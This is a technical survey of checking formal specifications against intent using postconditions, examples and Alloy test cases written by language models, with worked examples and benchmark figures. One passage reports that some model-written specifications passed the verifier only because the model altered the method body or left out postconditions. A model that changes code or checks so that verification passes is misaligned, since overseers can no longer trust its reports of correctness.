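# Checking a formal specification with postconditions, examples and test scenarios written by language models

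## Why a proved program can still be wrong

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer program does what its specification requires. A specification is a statement of required behaviour in a logical language, exact enough for a machine to check a program against it. Unlike ordinary testing, which tries a program on some inputs, a proof covers every permitted input, including those nobody thought to try.

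Somebody has to write the specification, starting from an intent, which is what the person who asked for the program wants it to do. People mostly state intents in a few sentences of ordinary language, and it is easy to get the translation into logic slightly wrong. A program that provably meets a slightly wrong specification is still wrong. Brooks (1986) argued in *No Silver Bullet* that even perfect verification can only establish that a program meets its specification, and that much of the real work of programming lies in "the debugging of the specification".

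Language models provide a new way to help debug the specification. A model reads the request in ordinary language and writes a separate account of what the program should do, as formulas, worked examples or difficult cases to test. A machine then compares this account with the specification, and if the two conflict, at least one is wrong.

### What a proof establishes

The specification of a single function usually has two parts. The precondition fixes which inputs the function has to handle. The postcondition is a formula relating inputs to outputs, and it must hold after every successful run. For a function that takes square roots of whole numbers, the precondition might be that the input is a perfect square, and the postcondition that the output multiplied by itself gives the input. (This specification already has a hole in it. For the input 9 it allows −3 as well as 3, and most people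 who ask for a square root want 3.)

*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) gives a compact statement of what a correctness proof delivers. Write P for the program, φ for the precondition and ψ for the postcondition. Then, for all states s and t:

> if φ(s) holds, and P started in s finishes in t, then ψ(s, t) holds.

The statement covers only runs that finish, so termination needs a separate proof. It also doesn't include the intent, because φ and ψ come from outside it. The paper therefore separates three tasks: formalization chooses φ and ψ, verification proves the implication, and validation checks whether φ and ψ capture what somebody requested.

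A tool called a verifier proves the implication. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenJML, a verifier for Java, does this. The programmer annotates a method with "requires" clauses, which are preconditions, and "ensures" clauses, which are postconditions. OpenJML translates the code and the clauses into a set of logical obligations and passes these to a solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of values makes a formula true. To prove that a property always holds, the verifier gives the solver the property's negation. If no assignment of values makes the negation true, the property is proved.

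No step in this chain takes the ordinary-language request as input. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the consequence with a request to sort a list. Suppose the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that specification, since an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input, but no verifier can detect that this clause is missing. The paper also uses 182 deliberately mismatched pairs of an English description and a contract in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. All 182 still verify. The pairs were selected that way, so this is not a failure rate, but it shows how easy it is to produce such mismatches in textbook-sized programs.

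Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that no tool can fully check a specification against the user's intent, because the user is the only oracle (source of right answers) for whether the specification is correct. His example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user wants [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, while another wants [1, 3, 4], which leaves out every number that was repeated. The request fits both results, and only the user can say which is right. Dong, Sun and colleagues (2024) similarly observe in *ConAIR* that in many cases only the developer knows whether the output of a single test is correct. Every automatic check of a specification therefore uses a stand-in for the intent, and the quality of that stand-in limits what the check can show.

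### A running example

Problem 135 of HumanEval, a widely used collection of short Python exercises, can illustrate most of the ideas here. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study how specifications go wrong. The function receives a list of numbers and must return the largest index i at which the element is smaller than the one just before it, or −1 if there is no such index. Indices start at 0. The task text gives two examples: [1, 2, 4, 3, 5] should yield 3, and [1, 2, 3] should yield −1. It also states that the list contains no duplicate values, which can be used directly as a precondition.

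Two abbreviations from Dai and colleagues make the postconditions short. Here a is the list and r is the returned value.

- descend_at(i, a): 1 ≤ i < length of a, and a[i] < a[i−1].
- largest(r, a): for every i, if descend_at(i, a) then i ≤ r.

With these, a correct postcondition is:

> (descend_at(r, a) and largest(r, a)) or (r = −1 and there is no i with descend_at(i, a))

Now drop the second half of the last bracket:

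> (descend_at(r, a) and largest(r, a)) or r = −1

This formula is too weak. It accepts every correct answer, but it also accepts −1 for any input. For [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], the correct answer is 1, because 0 is smaller than 6, but the formula also accepts −1. When Dai and colleagues asked the model Qwen3.6-Flash for 30 specifications of this task, 8 had this flaw and only 5 were correct.

Dropping the −1 case altogether gives an error in the other direction:

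> descend_at(r, a) and largest(r, a)

This one is too strong. On a list with no descent, such as [1, 2, 3], no output satisfies it, not even the intended answer −1.

| Input | Output | Intended? | Correct formula | Too weak | Too strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] | 1 | yes | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] | −1 | no | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| [1, 2, 3] | −1 | yes | accepts | accepts | rejects |

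Checking code against the weak formula can let a faulty program pass. Dai and colleagues give one that scans the list backwards and stops one step early, so it never compares the second element with the first and wrongly returns −1 on [6, 0, 1, 2, 3]. It gets both worked examples in the task right, and its result satisfies the weak formula on every list, so a proof that it meets the formula would be valid. A one-line program that always returns −1 also satisfies the formula.

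A bad precondition can have the same effect when the postcondition is correct. If the precondition requires a list in ascending order, the one-line program meets the specification even with the correct formula above, because the lists on which it would fail no longer count as inputs.

### Too strong, too weak, and two words to distrust

A specification is too strong if it rejects behaviour the user intends, and too weak if it admits behaviour the user does not intend. A precondition that excludes inputs the user meant to allow is too strong, but it loosens the requirements on the program, because the proof does not cover those inputs and the program may do anything on them.

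A specification can be too weak in one place and too strict in another. Misu and colleagues give an example that a model wrote for a Java method called changeCase, which swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter become some uppercase letter, so it allows b to become Q. It requires nothing for other inputs. The precondition excludes characters such as + and ~, which the method handles correctly. OpenJML verifies the method against this specification without an error.

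Recent models make errors of each kind. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which tests models on writing specifications for programming-contest problems, describes a problem where the two numbers in each output pair had to have no common factor greater than 1. The model gpt5.3-codex required only that they not both be even, so its specification accepted the pair (3, 6). On another problem, gemini-3.1pro wrote an elaborate postcondition that rejected correct solutions. Two models also wrote preconditions that were too weak, omitting a guarantee about the input that any proof of the output's correctness would have needed.

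An error that makes a specification too strong is usually noticed, because the proof of a correct program fails and someone looks for the reason. (A proof may also fail only because the solver stopped without finding an answer.) When the specification is too weak, the proof succeeds, so nobody has a reason to look for the error.

Most papers on the subject use the terms "sound" and "complete" instead, but the words don't always mean the same thing. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it does not reject valid behaviour, and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. Dai and colleagues swap the two meanings, so a specification is sound if everything it admits is intended, and complete if it admits everything intended. Both usages have good precedents in logic. The formula that lets −1 through for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] is too weak, which makes it sound but incomplete in Lahiri's terms, and complete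 but unsound in those of Dai and colleagues. A specification that is too strong is unsound for Lahiri and incomplete for Dai and colleagues.

### How much verified specifications leave out

A verifier can accept a specification that isn't useful. Misu and colleagues studied 14,936 specifications that OpenJML had accepted for 782 Java methods. Six language models under eleven prompting set-ups wrote most of them, and two older tools that don't use language models, Houdini and Daikon, generated the rest. Of the accepted specifications, 3,395 (22.7%) had no postcondition. In 1,888 of those, the output was the original program with no annotation, which the verifier accepts because there is nothing to prove. In another 5.6% of the accepted specifications, the model had changed the program, most often the method body, so the proof applied to different code.

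To grade the rest, Misu and colleagues took five known-good pairs of input and output for each method. They replaced the method's body with a stub that fixes the input and output, and had the verifier prove either that the specification accepts the pair or that it rejects it. They then repeated the check with wrong outputs, made for instance by adding or subtracting 1. Of the verified specifications, 35.6% accepted at least three quarters of the known-good pairs and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong outputs. Among those that had a postcondition and unaltered code, the share was still a little under half.

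These percentages come from a mixed pool of specifications and vary widely within it. About a third of the specifications from two of the prompting methods lacked a postcondition, compared with 2.6% from the third. Houdini verified the most program methods, 94.2% on one of the two benchmarks, largely by adding contradictory preconditions. In 90.7% of its verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition ruled out every valid input, so the proof covered no cases. The grading is also approximate, since it agreed with two human raters' overall judgement on 67 of 100 specifications and uses the benchmark's code to represent the intended behaviour.

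The gap remains in newer systems. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running gpt-6.1-sol, produced verified specifications for 88% of the tasks on the easier benchmark, but only 60% of tasks got one that passed the grading. On a sample of the harder benchmark, 74% of tasks got a verified specification and 25% got one that passed. When Misu and colleagues let the agent see its grades on a separate set of tests while it worked, the pass rates rose to 75% on the easier benchmark and 41% on the harder sample. Much of the weakness therefore seems to come from using the verifier as the only check.

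People who check specifications by reading them also miss errors. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements common to two lists. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". It requires every element of the result to occur in both lists and forbids repeats, but does not require the shared elements to appear in the result, so an empty list always satisfies it.

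### Who writes the specification, and who writes the checks

The remedy is to compare the specification with a second reading of the intent. A model-written check is a postcondition, example or scenario that a language model derives from the stated intent for this purpose. A positive example is a concrete case the specification should accept, and a negative example is one it should reject. In the running task, a model given the English description might propose [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] with output 1 as a positive example and the same list with output −1 as a negative one. The too-weak formula accepts both, so the negative example reveals its flaw.

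The method doesn't always work this well. The model can misinterpret the task and flag a correct specification, which is a false alarm. A wrong specification can also pass every check, which is a miss. How often each happens depends heavily on who wrote the specification.

In one arrangement, a person writes the specification and a model writes the checks. The specification can still be wrong. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming problems with human-written specifications in the proof language Lean. The audit found arguable errors in 80 of them, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. So a model checking a human-written specification may have many errors to catch, and the person who wrote it is often available to settle disagreements.

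Models sometimes write both the program and its specification, which Amster and colleagues describe as increasingly common. The specification may then not be an independent check on the program. *AuXSpec* (2026) pairs logical postconditions with executable versions and proves that the two agree. Human review and the proof attempts together revealed 14 specification errors in its 300 test problems. In 9 of these cases the proof had already succeeded, because the executable version exactly matched the wrong postcondition.

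Suppose a user makes Lahiri's request to remove duplicates, and wants every repeated number removed entirely. If she writes the specification herself and a model writes the example [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] → [1, 2, 3, 4], the two conflict, and she learns that her English was ambiguous. If a model writes both and keeps one copy of each number, the specification and example agree because they share the same error. The proof succeeds, and she receives a program that leaves the 2 in the list.

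## Generating postconditions from the stated intent

The most direct check a language model can write is a second postcondition. The model is given the request but not the specification, and writes a formula that every intended output should satisfy.

Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) named this task nl2postcond in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* and proposed a way to score the results. They wanted to test code, but their findings also matter for testing specifications, because a postcondition that accepts a wrong output can't expose a program that produces it or a specification that allows it. The models they used are long out of date, but later papers still reuse their prompt, faulty programs and scores, so the newer results are hard to understand without knowing these.

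### What the prompt asks for

The prompt contains a function's name, parameters and English description. The model must write a postcondition as a Python assert statement, which raises an error if its condition is false. The condition must be a general rule, and running it must not change anything. When Endres and colleagues left those instructions out, models tended to write tests of single inputs or blocks of code with side effects.

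The "base" prompt asks for a postcondition covering the function's whole behaviour, while the "simple" prompt asks for one covering a single aspect of it. Each prompt came with or without the code of a reference implementation, a program that the benchmark treats as correct.

One exercise shows how the base and simple prompts differ. The function must replace spaces in a text with underscores, except that a run of more than two spaces becomes a single hyphen. With the base prompt, GPT-4 tried to write the whole rule as one expression and got it wrong, so the postcondition rejected correct outputs. With the simple prompt, it wrote that the result contains no spaces. This postcondition accepts every correct output, but it also accepts wrong ones, such as an empty string returned for a non-empty text.

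A prompt for checking a specification should leave out the code, because a postcondition derived from code tends to describe what the code does, including its bugs. Leaving it out also seems to do little harm when the description is good. On short Python exercises, Endres and colleagues found no significant difference in correctness between postconditions generated with and without the reference code (p = 0.42). Those generated with the code caught about 5% more faulty programs, a difference just short of significance, but the extra catches seemed to come from postconditions that re-implemented the reference.

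### Two scores, with a worked example

A useful postcondition accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones, and nl2postcond scores these separately.

Endres and colleagues count a postcondition as correct if the reference implementation satisfies it on every test input. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so they collect m postconditions per problem and estimate the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one correct one. If c of the m are correct, that chance is:

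> accept@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If a model writes ten postconditions for a problem and three are correct, accept@1 is 3/10. For k = 5 there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible selections, of which C(7, 5) = 21 contain only wrong postconditions, so accept@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The published figures average this over all problems. A high accept@5 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the five postconditions are correct, so accept@1 is the figure to use when there is no answer key.

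The formula "true" accepts every output and would get full marks on correctness. The other score therefore uses mutants, which are faulty variants of a correct program. A postcondition kills a mutant if it rejects the mutant's output on at least one test input. For a correct postcondition:

> bug-completeness score = number of mutants killed / number of mutants

For a set of postconditions, the score counts every mutant that at least one correct member kills.

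The running example, where the function returns the position of the last drop in a list, makes the calculation concrete. Take the test inputs [1, 2, 4, 3, 5], [1, 2, 3], [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] and [4, 1, 3, 2], whose correct outputs are 3, −1, 1 and 3. Four mutants will do:

- A always returns −1.
- B scans backwards and stops one step early, so it returns −1 on [6, 0, 1, 2, 3].
- C returns the smallest such index instead of the largest, which gives 1 on [4, 1, 3, 2].
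- D returns the last index of the list when it should return −1, which gives 2 on [1, 2, 3].

| Postcondition | A | B | C | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r is an integer | – | – | – | – | 0/4 |
| r = −1 or descend_at(r, a) | – | – | – | killed | 1/4 |
| largest(r, a) | killed | killed | killed | – | 3/4 |
| the two lines above, as a set | killed | killed | killed | killed | 4/4 |
| the too-weak formula: (descend_at(r, a) and largest(r, a)) or r = −1 | – | – | killed | killed | 2/4 |

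All of these postconditions are correct in the sense of the first score. The second row requires the answer to be either −1 or the position of a drop, and the third requires that no drop lie to the right of the answer. Together they are logically equivalent to the correct specification.

### GPT-4's trade-off in 2023

Endres and colleagues used EvalPlus, which expands the tests for the 164 HumanEval problems to about 775 per problem. Three models each wrote ten postconditions per problem for each of the four prompts, 19,680 in all.

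To produce the mutants, GPT-3.5 wrote 200 solutions to each problem, and those that failed a test became "natural" mutants. It then wrote 200 more with instructions to include an error. Removing mutants that failed the same tests as another left between 4 and 233 per problem, with a median of 55. A model's own failed attempts were expected to look more like real mistakes than the output of traditional mutation tools, which change one or two operators in a correct program.

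GPT-4, working from the English text alone, did as follows:

| | Base prompt | Simple prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Postconditions that were correct (accept@1) | 63% | 77% |
| Problems with at least one correct postcondition in ten | 144 of 164 | 158 of 164 |
| Average share of mutants killed by a correct postcondition | 85% | 52% |
| The same, natural mutants only | 81% | 40% |
| Problems where all the correct postconditions together killed every mutant | 62.2% | 29.3% |

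Asking GPT-4 for less made it correct more often, but its correct postconditions were much weaker. The passing grades seem reliable, since only 1.1% of 900 hand-labelled postconditions were affected by a gap in the tests.

Those 900 all came from GPT-4's simple prompt, and they help explain why its postconditions killed so few mutants. The most common ingredient, present in 47.4% of them, was a check on the type of the result, such as whether it is an integer. Type checks killed 14% of natural mutants on average. Bounds such as "the result is at least 0" appeared in 30.8% and killed 23%. Arithmetic equalities, which require some part of the output to equal an expression in the input, killed 82% but appeared in only 17.5%. The labelling doesn't include base postconditions, so we can't tell how much of their advantage comes from a different mix of ingredients.

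Type checks are even less useful for checking a specification in a language like Dafny or Java, where the result's type is fixed before verification starts. A prompt for this purpose might as well tell the model not to write them.

### Real bugs in Java projects

The same study tried GPT-4 and StarChat, an openly available model, on Defects4J, a collection of historical bugs from Java projects. It considered 525 bugs, whose fixes had changed 840 functions, and used only the simple prompt. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if it passed all tests on the fixed code and failed at least one on the buggy code.

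Together, the postconditions from both models and two prompts, one of which included the buggy code, caught 64 of the 525 bugs (12.2%). GPT-4's postconditions caught 47 bugs when the prompt included the code and 35 (under 7%) when it included only the comments.

One of the bugs was in a function that wraps text. Its documentation gives a parameter for the maximum number of characters per line, but the function's indentation made some later lines too long. Without seeing the code, GPT-4 wrote a postcondition that no line of the result may exceed that limit.

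A developer in the middle of a project would have had a harder time than these figures suggest. The study identified good postconditions by running them on the fixed code, which a developer doesn't have until the bug is fixed. Only 32% of the postconditions GPT-4 wrote from comments alone were correct on the fixed code, rising to 39% when the prompt included the buggy code. Many of the rest didn't compile, which is harmless, but the others would have raised false alarms.

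Endres and colleagues also ran Daikon, an older tool that infers properties from a program's runs, on 101 bugs that either their method or a rival had caught. In three cases, Daikon produced a postcondition that distinguished the buggy code from the fixed code, but two of the three overfitted the test values. Daikon keeps only properties that the observed runs satisfy, so its postconditions can hardly contradict those runs.

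### GPT-5 and the missing preconditions

The models behind these numbers are now outdated. Two years later, Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, gave the nl2postcond prompt to the chat version of GPT-5, and 86.6% of the postconditions passed the tests. When they replaced the tests with CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs on which a Python assertion fails, only 13.0% passed.

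Most of the losses had nothing to do with the outputs. Consider a function that returns the largest prime factor of n, where the description says that n is greater than 1 and not prime. An nl2postcond answer for this exercise states that the result divides n and is prime, and leaves out the restriction on n. CrossHair duly reports a failure for n = 1, an input that nobody meant to allow. (The postcondition also fails to say that the factor must be the largest, and CrossHair does not report that, because the reference implementation gets it right.)

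The same thing will happen when a solver compares a postcondition with a specification. The solver looks for any input on which they differ, so if the language model hasn't stated which inputs are valid, many of the differences will be false alarms. Using the specification's own precondition removes these false alarms, but then errors in that precondition go unchecked.

Richter and Wehrheim therefore asked for a contract (a precondition and a postcondition), still from the signature and the English text alone. With that prompt, 89.0% of GPT-5's contracts passed the tests, and for 81.1%, CrossHair found no counterexample in 60 seconds of checking against the reference implementation. CrossHair often can't search every input, so finding no counterexample is weaker than a proof.

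Dai and colleagues cite this study for the finding that 39.5% of the GPT-5 contracts that raised no false alarm on the reference implementation also rejected every mutant. A table caption in the study supports that reading, giving the figure as a share of the contracts that survived CrossHair, but the running text gives it as a share of all contracts generated. On either reading, fewer than half of GPT-5's contracts both survived and rejected every mutant. If the caption is right, about 32% of all contracts did so. If the running text is right, 39.5% did, which is about 49% of the survivors.

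The 39.5% also depends on stored inputs already known to expose each mutant. When CrossHair had to find such inputs itself, the figure fell to 29.9%. This condition is more realistic for anyone without a set of known faults, although part of the drop comes from the limits of CrossHair rather than the contracts.

Comparing 39.5% directly with GPT-4's results from 2023 would understate how much has changed. The mutants are the same, but GPT-4's postconditions only had to pass tests, while GPT-5's contracts first had to pass a search for counterexamples. With the old prompt and this stricter requirement, GPT-5 scored 7.3%.

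Contracts also did better on people's programming mistakes. Richter and Wehrheim took 31 faulty solutions to introductory programming tasks. CrossHair found 14 of the bugs with GPT-5's contracts and 3 with postconditions from the old prompt. Even with the human-written specification, it could confirm only 19.

### Newer tests and a generator that uses feedback

HumanEval has been public for years, so models may have seen its problems in training. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, wrote 40 new tasks and asked 24 models to write full preconditions and postconditions from English descriptions. No model got all 40 right. Preconditions were easier than postconditions, and many of the commercial models' wrong answers were nearly right. Some wrong answers passed the hand-written tests and failed only on automatically generated ones.

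Postconditions are even harder to generate for real projects. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) collects 420 Python and Java methods, averaging about 30 lines, from 121 open-source projects. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote sets of postconditions from the documentation, the code or both. A set counted as complete if it passed the project's tests and killed every mutant. GPT-5 did best, with complete sets for at most 17% of the Python methods and 43% of the Java ones. For most of the models, fewer than half of the sets that passed the tests were complete, and the gap between passing and being complete grew with longer methods and more dependencies on other code. Killing all of about two dozen mutants is a strict standard, so an incomplete set may still be a decent check. Even so, finding no conflict between a specification and a generated postcondition is weak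 evidence that the specification is correct, particularly outside textbook exercises.

Some newer generators have far higher reported scores. *SpecMind* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2026) lets a model try out candidate assertions, see the results, and decide when to submit a final version. On the EvalPlus problems, with the openly available model Llama 4 Scout, the postconditions were correct 99.4% of the time and killed 89.6% of mutants. With one pass of the nl2postcond prompt, the same model reached 73.3% and 36.0%. More attempts alone don't explain the improvement, because up to twelve independent tries with the nl2postcond prompt reached only 84.9% and 52.6%.

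One of their examples shows where the improvement comes from. A function takes a list of positive integers and returns the largest number that occurs at least as many times as its own value, or −1 if there is none. A full postcondition needs four clauses:

1. The result is −1 or a positive number from the list.
2. A positive result occurs at least as often as its value.
3. A positive result is the largest number for which that is true.
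4. If the result is −1, no number in the list qualifies.

The single pass produced only the first clause. A simpler feedback loop, which resubmitted until its score was high enough, found the first three but never the fourth. Its assertions kept starting with "the result is −1 or", so a program that always returns −1 satisfied them, the same flaw as in the too-weak formula of the running example. The exploratory version dropped this opening on its fifth attempt and found the fourth clause.

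Unfortunately, someone checking a specification can't use most of this. SpecMind's prompt contains the function's code, and its feedback comes from tests and mutants built around a trusted implementation. Anyone who had those could run them against the specification directly. SpecMind also seems to use the same mutants to guide the search and to evaluate the result, which would inflate the score. On 384 pairs of buggy and correct programs from programming contests, the postconditions caught at most 39.6% of the bugs, even though the model worked from the correct program. The old prompt caught 27.9% in the same number of tries.

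A reduced form of the method could still work from a request alone, without a reference implementation. The worked examples in the request can serve as tests, and altered outputs for the same inputs can show whether a postcondition rejects anything. The scores from Le and colleagues don't measure how well this would work.

### Several narrow postconditions or one full one

Several narrow postconditions are usually better than one full postcondition for checking a specification, mainly because they make a disagreement easier to diagnose. In the running example, suppose someone has written the too-weak formula as the specification. It meets the narrow condition "r = −1 or descend_at(r, a)" on every input, but it breaks the other one, largest(r, a), because it allows −1 for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] although there is a drop at index 1. The failure of this condition shows that the specification allows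 an answer with a drop to its right. A full postcondition would also conflict with the specification on this input, but then somebody has to work out which part of which formula is responsible, and may have to read two long formulas to do so.

Narrow postconditions also put ambiguities in a form that a person can resolve. Endres and colleagues show two postconditions that GPT-4 wrote for Lahiri's request to remove duplicates. One requires the result to have as many distinct values as the input, and the other requires every returned number to occur exactly once in the input. A user whose specification conflicts with the first can quickly see that the question is whether to keep one copy of a repeated number or remove every copy.

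Simpler postconditions are also more often correct, at 77% against 63% for GPT-4. Newer evidence from Richter and Wehrheim points the same way. They observed that models asked for contracts tend to split the postcondition into several simpler assertions, which pass the tests more often. Even when they gave both methods the correct precondition, so that only the postconditions mattered, the contract prompt was better at avoiding false alarms and killing mutants. The two prompts differ in other respects, so the splitting may not explain all of the improvement.

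More postconditions mean more chances of a false alarm. If each has a 23% chance of being wrong, as with GPT-4's simple prompt, and the errors are independent, then a batch of five contains at least one wrong postcondition 73% of the time. The errors are clearly not independent, because independent errors at that rate would put accept@5 above 99.9%, and the measured value was 94%. The model must therefore fail repeatedly on some problems. This makes 73% an overestimate, but it also makes asking the same model again a poor way to check whether an alarm is false.

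The larger drawback of simple postconditions is that they detect fewer bugs. A correct simple postcondition from GPT-4 killed 52% of mutants, compared with 85% for a correct base one, and the gap was wider on natural mutants. Collecting more simple postconditions barely helped. At least one killed every mutant by itself for 26.2% of the problems, and pooling all the correct ones for each problem raised this only to 29.3%. Ten separate answers to "state one aspect" evidently repeat many of the same checks, often of the result's type.

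So the prompt should ask for a list of different requirements at once, each with its own assertion, and should specifically ask for equalities and for the conditions under which special values such as −1 or an empty list are allowed. The reference sets that Zhang and Zhai compiled for real methods contain an average of 3.6 postconditions in Python and 5.5 in Java, a rough guide to how long the list needs to be. None of these studies measured how much of the lost detection such a prompt recovers. Where a miss would have serious consequences, it makes sense to add one full postcondition and accept that its alarms will take longer to investigate.

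Narrow postconditions, however many there are, cannot catch a specification that rejects correct outputs. Each is a condition that every acceptable output must meet, so it can expose only a specification that accepts too much. The too-strong formula in the running example, descend_at(r, a) and largest(r, a), accepts no output for [1, 2, 3]. This leaves nothing for either narrow condition to reject, so the formula passes both. A full postcondition can reveal the problem, because it accepts −1 for this list and the specification does not. A single positive example, [1, 2, 3] with output −1, also reveals it and is much easier to get right.

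## Generating examples and edge-case scenarios

Language models can write many examples like [1, 2, 3] → −1, and a reader can judge them without knowing formal logic. How useful the examples are depends on whether their expected answers are correct and whether they cover the edge cases where specifications go wrong.

### What an example has to contain

An example for a function needs a value for every input and the complete expected output. "A list whose only drop comes at the start" is a good idea for a test, but a tool can't use it until somebody supplies a list and an output, such as [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] → 1.

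Many specifications describe which situations are allowed and involve no function. A specification for a university's records, for instance, might define who may take a course. An example for it is a complete situation, listing every person, every course and who takes what, labeled with whether the specification should accept or reject it. If the example leaves out whether somebody is a student, the specification may allow one way of filling the gap and forbid another, so the result of checking the example is of little use.

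Positive examples can reveal that a specification is too strong, and negative examples can reveal that it is too weak. The too-weak formula in the running task accepts the right answer for every list, so it passes every correct positive example. The too-strong formula rejects every wrong answer, so it passes every correct negative example. If each input has exactly one right output, replacing the output in a positive example with any other output gives a negative example. This doesn't work for a task like "return a shortest route", where a different route may be just as short.

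A precondition also needs examples, each made up of an input and a verdict on whether the function has to handle it. In the running task, [1, 2, 3] is valid and [2, 2] is invalid because the task rules out duplicates. *CodeSpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for specifications written by language models, collects 50 valid and 50 invalid inputs per problem. A language model writes the inputs, some of them deliberately invalid, and an online judge (a system that runs contest solutions automatically) decides which are valid. Somebody checking a new specification usually has no such judge, so the language model has to provide the verdicts too.

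The expected output of an example is usually harder to write than the input. A valid input only has to obey the stated format and limits, while the output requires working out what the program should do, with no trusted program to run. Software testers call this the oracle problem, and *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of the subject, notes that many programs offer no easy way to know the right output in advance. Mistakes in the output also do more harm, because they can raise false alarms, while an uninformative input only fails to find a problem.

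### GPT-5's test cases for Alloy specifications

In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) measured how well examples written by language models catch errors in human-written specifications. They used Alloy, a specification language that describes a domain as sets of things and relations between them. Its analyzer can decide whether a fully described situation satisfies a specification, so each example runs as a single command.

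The study covered 43 English requirements from four small Alloy models (descriptions of a domain): a course system, a photo-sharing network, a production line and a train station. All four are exercises on Alloy4Fun, a website that checks students' specifications against a hidden reference. Cunha and Macedo therefore had a reference specification for every requirement and thousands of students' incorrect attempts. For each requirement, they gave GPT-5 the English text and the Alloy model's declarations, and asked for N positive and N negative examples. Every example had to satisfy the earlier requirements in the same exercise.

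One requirement in the course system is "Only students can be enrolled in courses". Professors and students are both groups of persons, and the groups may overlap. A person may also belong to neither. GPT-5 wrote these two examples, among others:

- Positive: the only person is a student, not a professor, and takes the only course.
- Negative: a professor who is not a student takes two courses. There is also a student, who takes one of them.

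Suppose somebody specifies the requirement like this:

> all p : Person | p in Student implies some p.enrolled

This formula requires every student to take some course, which reverses the requirement. It correctly accepts the positive example, but it also accepts the negative one, because the only student there takes a course and the formula doesn't restrict the professor. The negative example therefore exposes the error. Swapping the two sides of "implies" corrects the specification, so that anybody who takes a course must be a student.

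If GPT-5 had left the student in the negative example without a course, the backwards formula would have rejected the example because of her, and the error would have gone unnoticed. So a negative example should break the requirement being tested and have nothing else wrong with it.

Another wrong specification passes both examples:

> all p : Professor | no p.enrolled

This says that no professor takes a course. It was the most common wrong answer among Cunha and Macedo's students, some of whom assumed that a professor can't also be a student. Exposing it requires a person who belongs to both groups or to neither:

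| Situation | Intended verdict | "Every student takes a course" | "No professor takes a course" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's positive example | accept | accepts | accepts |
| GPT-5's negative example | reject | **accepts** | rejects |
| Somebody who is both a student and a professor takes a course | accept | accepts | **rejects** |
| Somebody who is neither takes a course | reject | **accepts** | **accepts** |

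The bold entries are wrong verdicts. The professor formula is too strong in one place and too weak in another, and two reasonable examples revealed neither fault.

### How many of the examples were valid

With N = 3, GPT-5 had to write 258 examples. Cunha and Macedo counted an example as valid if it parsed in Alloy, described a possible situation, satisfied the earlier requirements, and got the expected verdict from the reference specification. They compared three prompts that differed mainly in how many sample test cases they included.

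| Prompt | Parsed | Described a possible situation | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot (five samples) | 255 | 255 | 247 (96%) |
| One-shot (one sample) | 226 | 208 | 205 (79%) |
| Zero-shot (no samples) | 137 | 120 | 118 (46%) |

The choice of prompt greatly affected how well GPT-5 wrote Alloy, but apparently had very little effect on how well it understood the requirements. With every prompt, 97% to 99% of the examples that described a possible situation were valid, though those from the weaker prompts may have been the easier ones. The few-shot prompt was also the cheapest, at $3.56 for the whole set compared with $4.20 for zero-shot, because GPT-5 needed less reasoning.

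Other language models did worse with the few-shot prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 81% and often failed to specify how many things of some kind a situation contained. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote 258 possible situations, but 56 of them broke an earlier requirement, so it scored between 75% and 78%. GPT-5 Mini reached 67%, mostly because of syntax errors, and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B produced only a few examples that Alloy could parse. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the syntax errors may matter less now.

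### The "colleagues" misreading

Cunha and Macedo ran GPT-5 three times with the few-shot prompt and inspected the 30 invalid examples out of 774. Eleven made the same mistake in Alloy's notation for an empty relation, which a short script could repair. Five violated an earlier requirement. The other 14 contradicted the reference specification. Those 14 are less than 2% of the total, but such examples raise false alarms.

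All 14 came from four requirements:

| Requirement | Wrong examples | How GPT-5 took it |
|---|---|---|
| A professor cannot teach colleagues | 9 negative | "Colleagues" means any other professor |
| Users can see everybody's ads, but other photos only from people they follow | 3 negative | Users must see every ad |
| Only students work on projects, and every project has somebody working on it | 1 negative | A student who is also a professor may not work on a project |
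| Components cannot be their own parts | 1 positive | Only direct parts count, so A may contain B while B contains A |

In the reference specification, "colleagues" are professors who teach some course together. The earlier requirements support this reading. Under them, every course has a teacher, only professors teach, and no professor teaches herself. If professors also couldn't teach any other professor, then no professor could take a course, although the Alloy model lets professors be students.

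People don't easily spot this argument either. Many students at first read the word as GPT-5 did, and students wrote 312 different wrong specifications for the requirement, more than for any other in the course system. GPT-5 was asked for three negative examples in each of three runs. It misread the word every time, so all its negative examples for this requirement were wrong. Running it again didn't help, and a student who had made the same mistake in her specification would probably have seen that specification pass every example.

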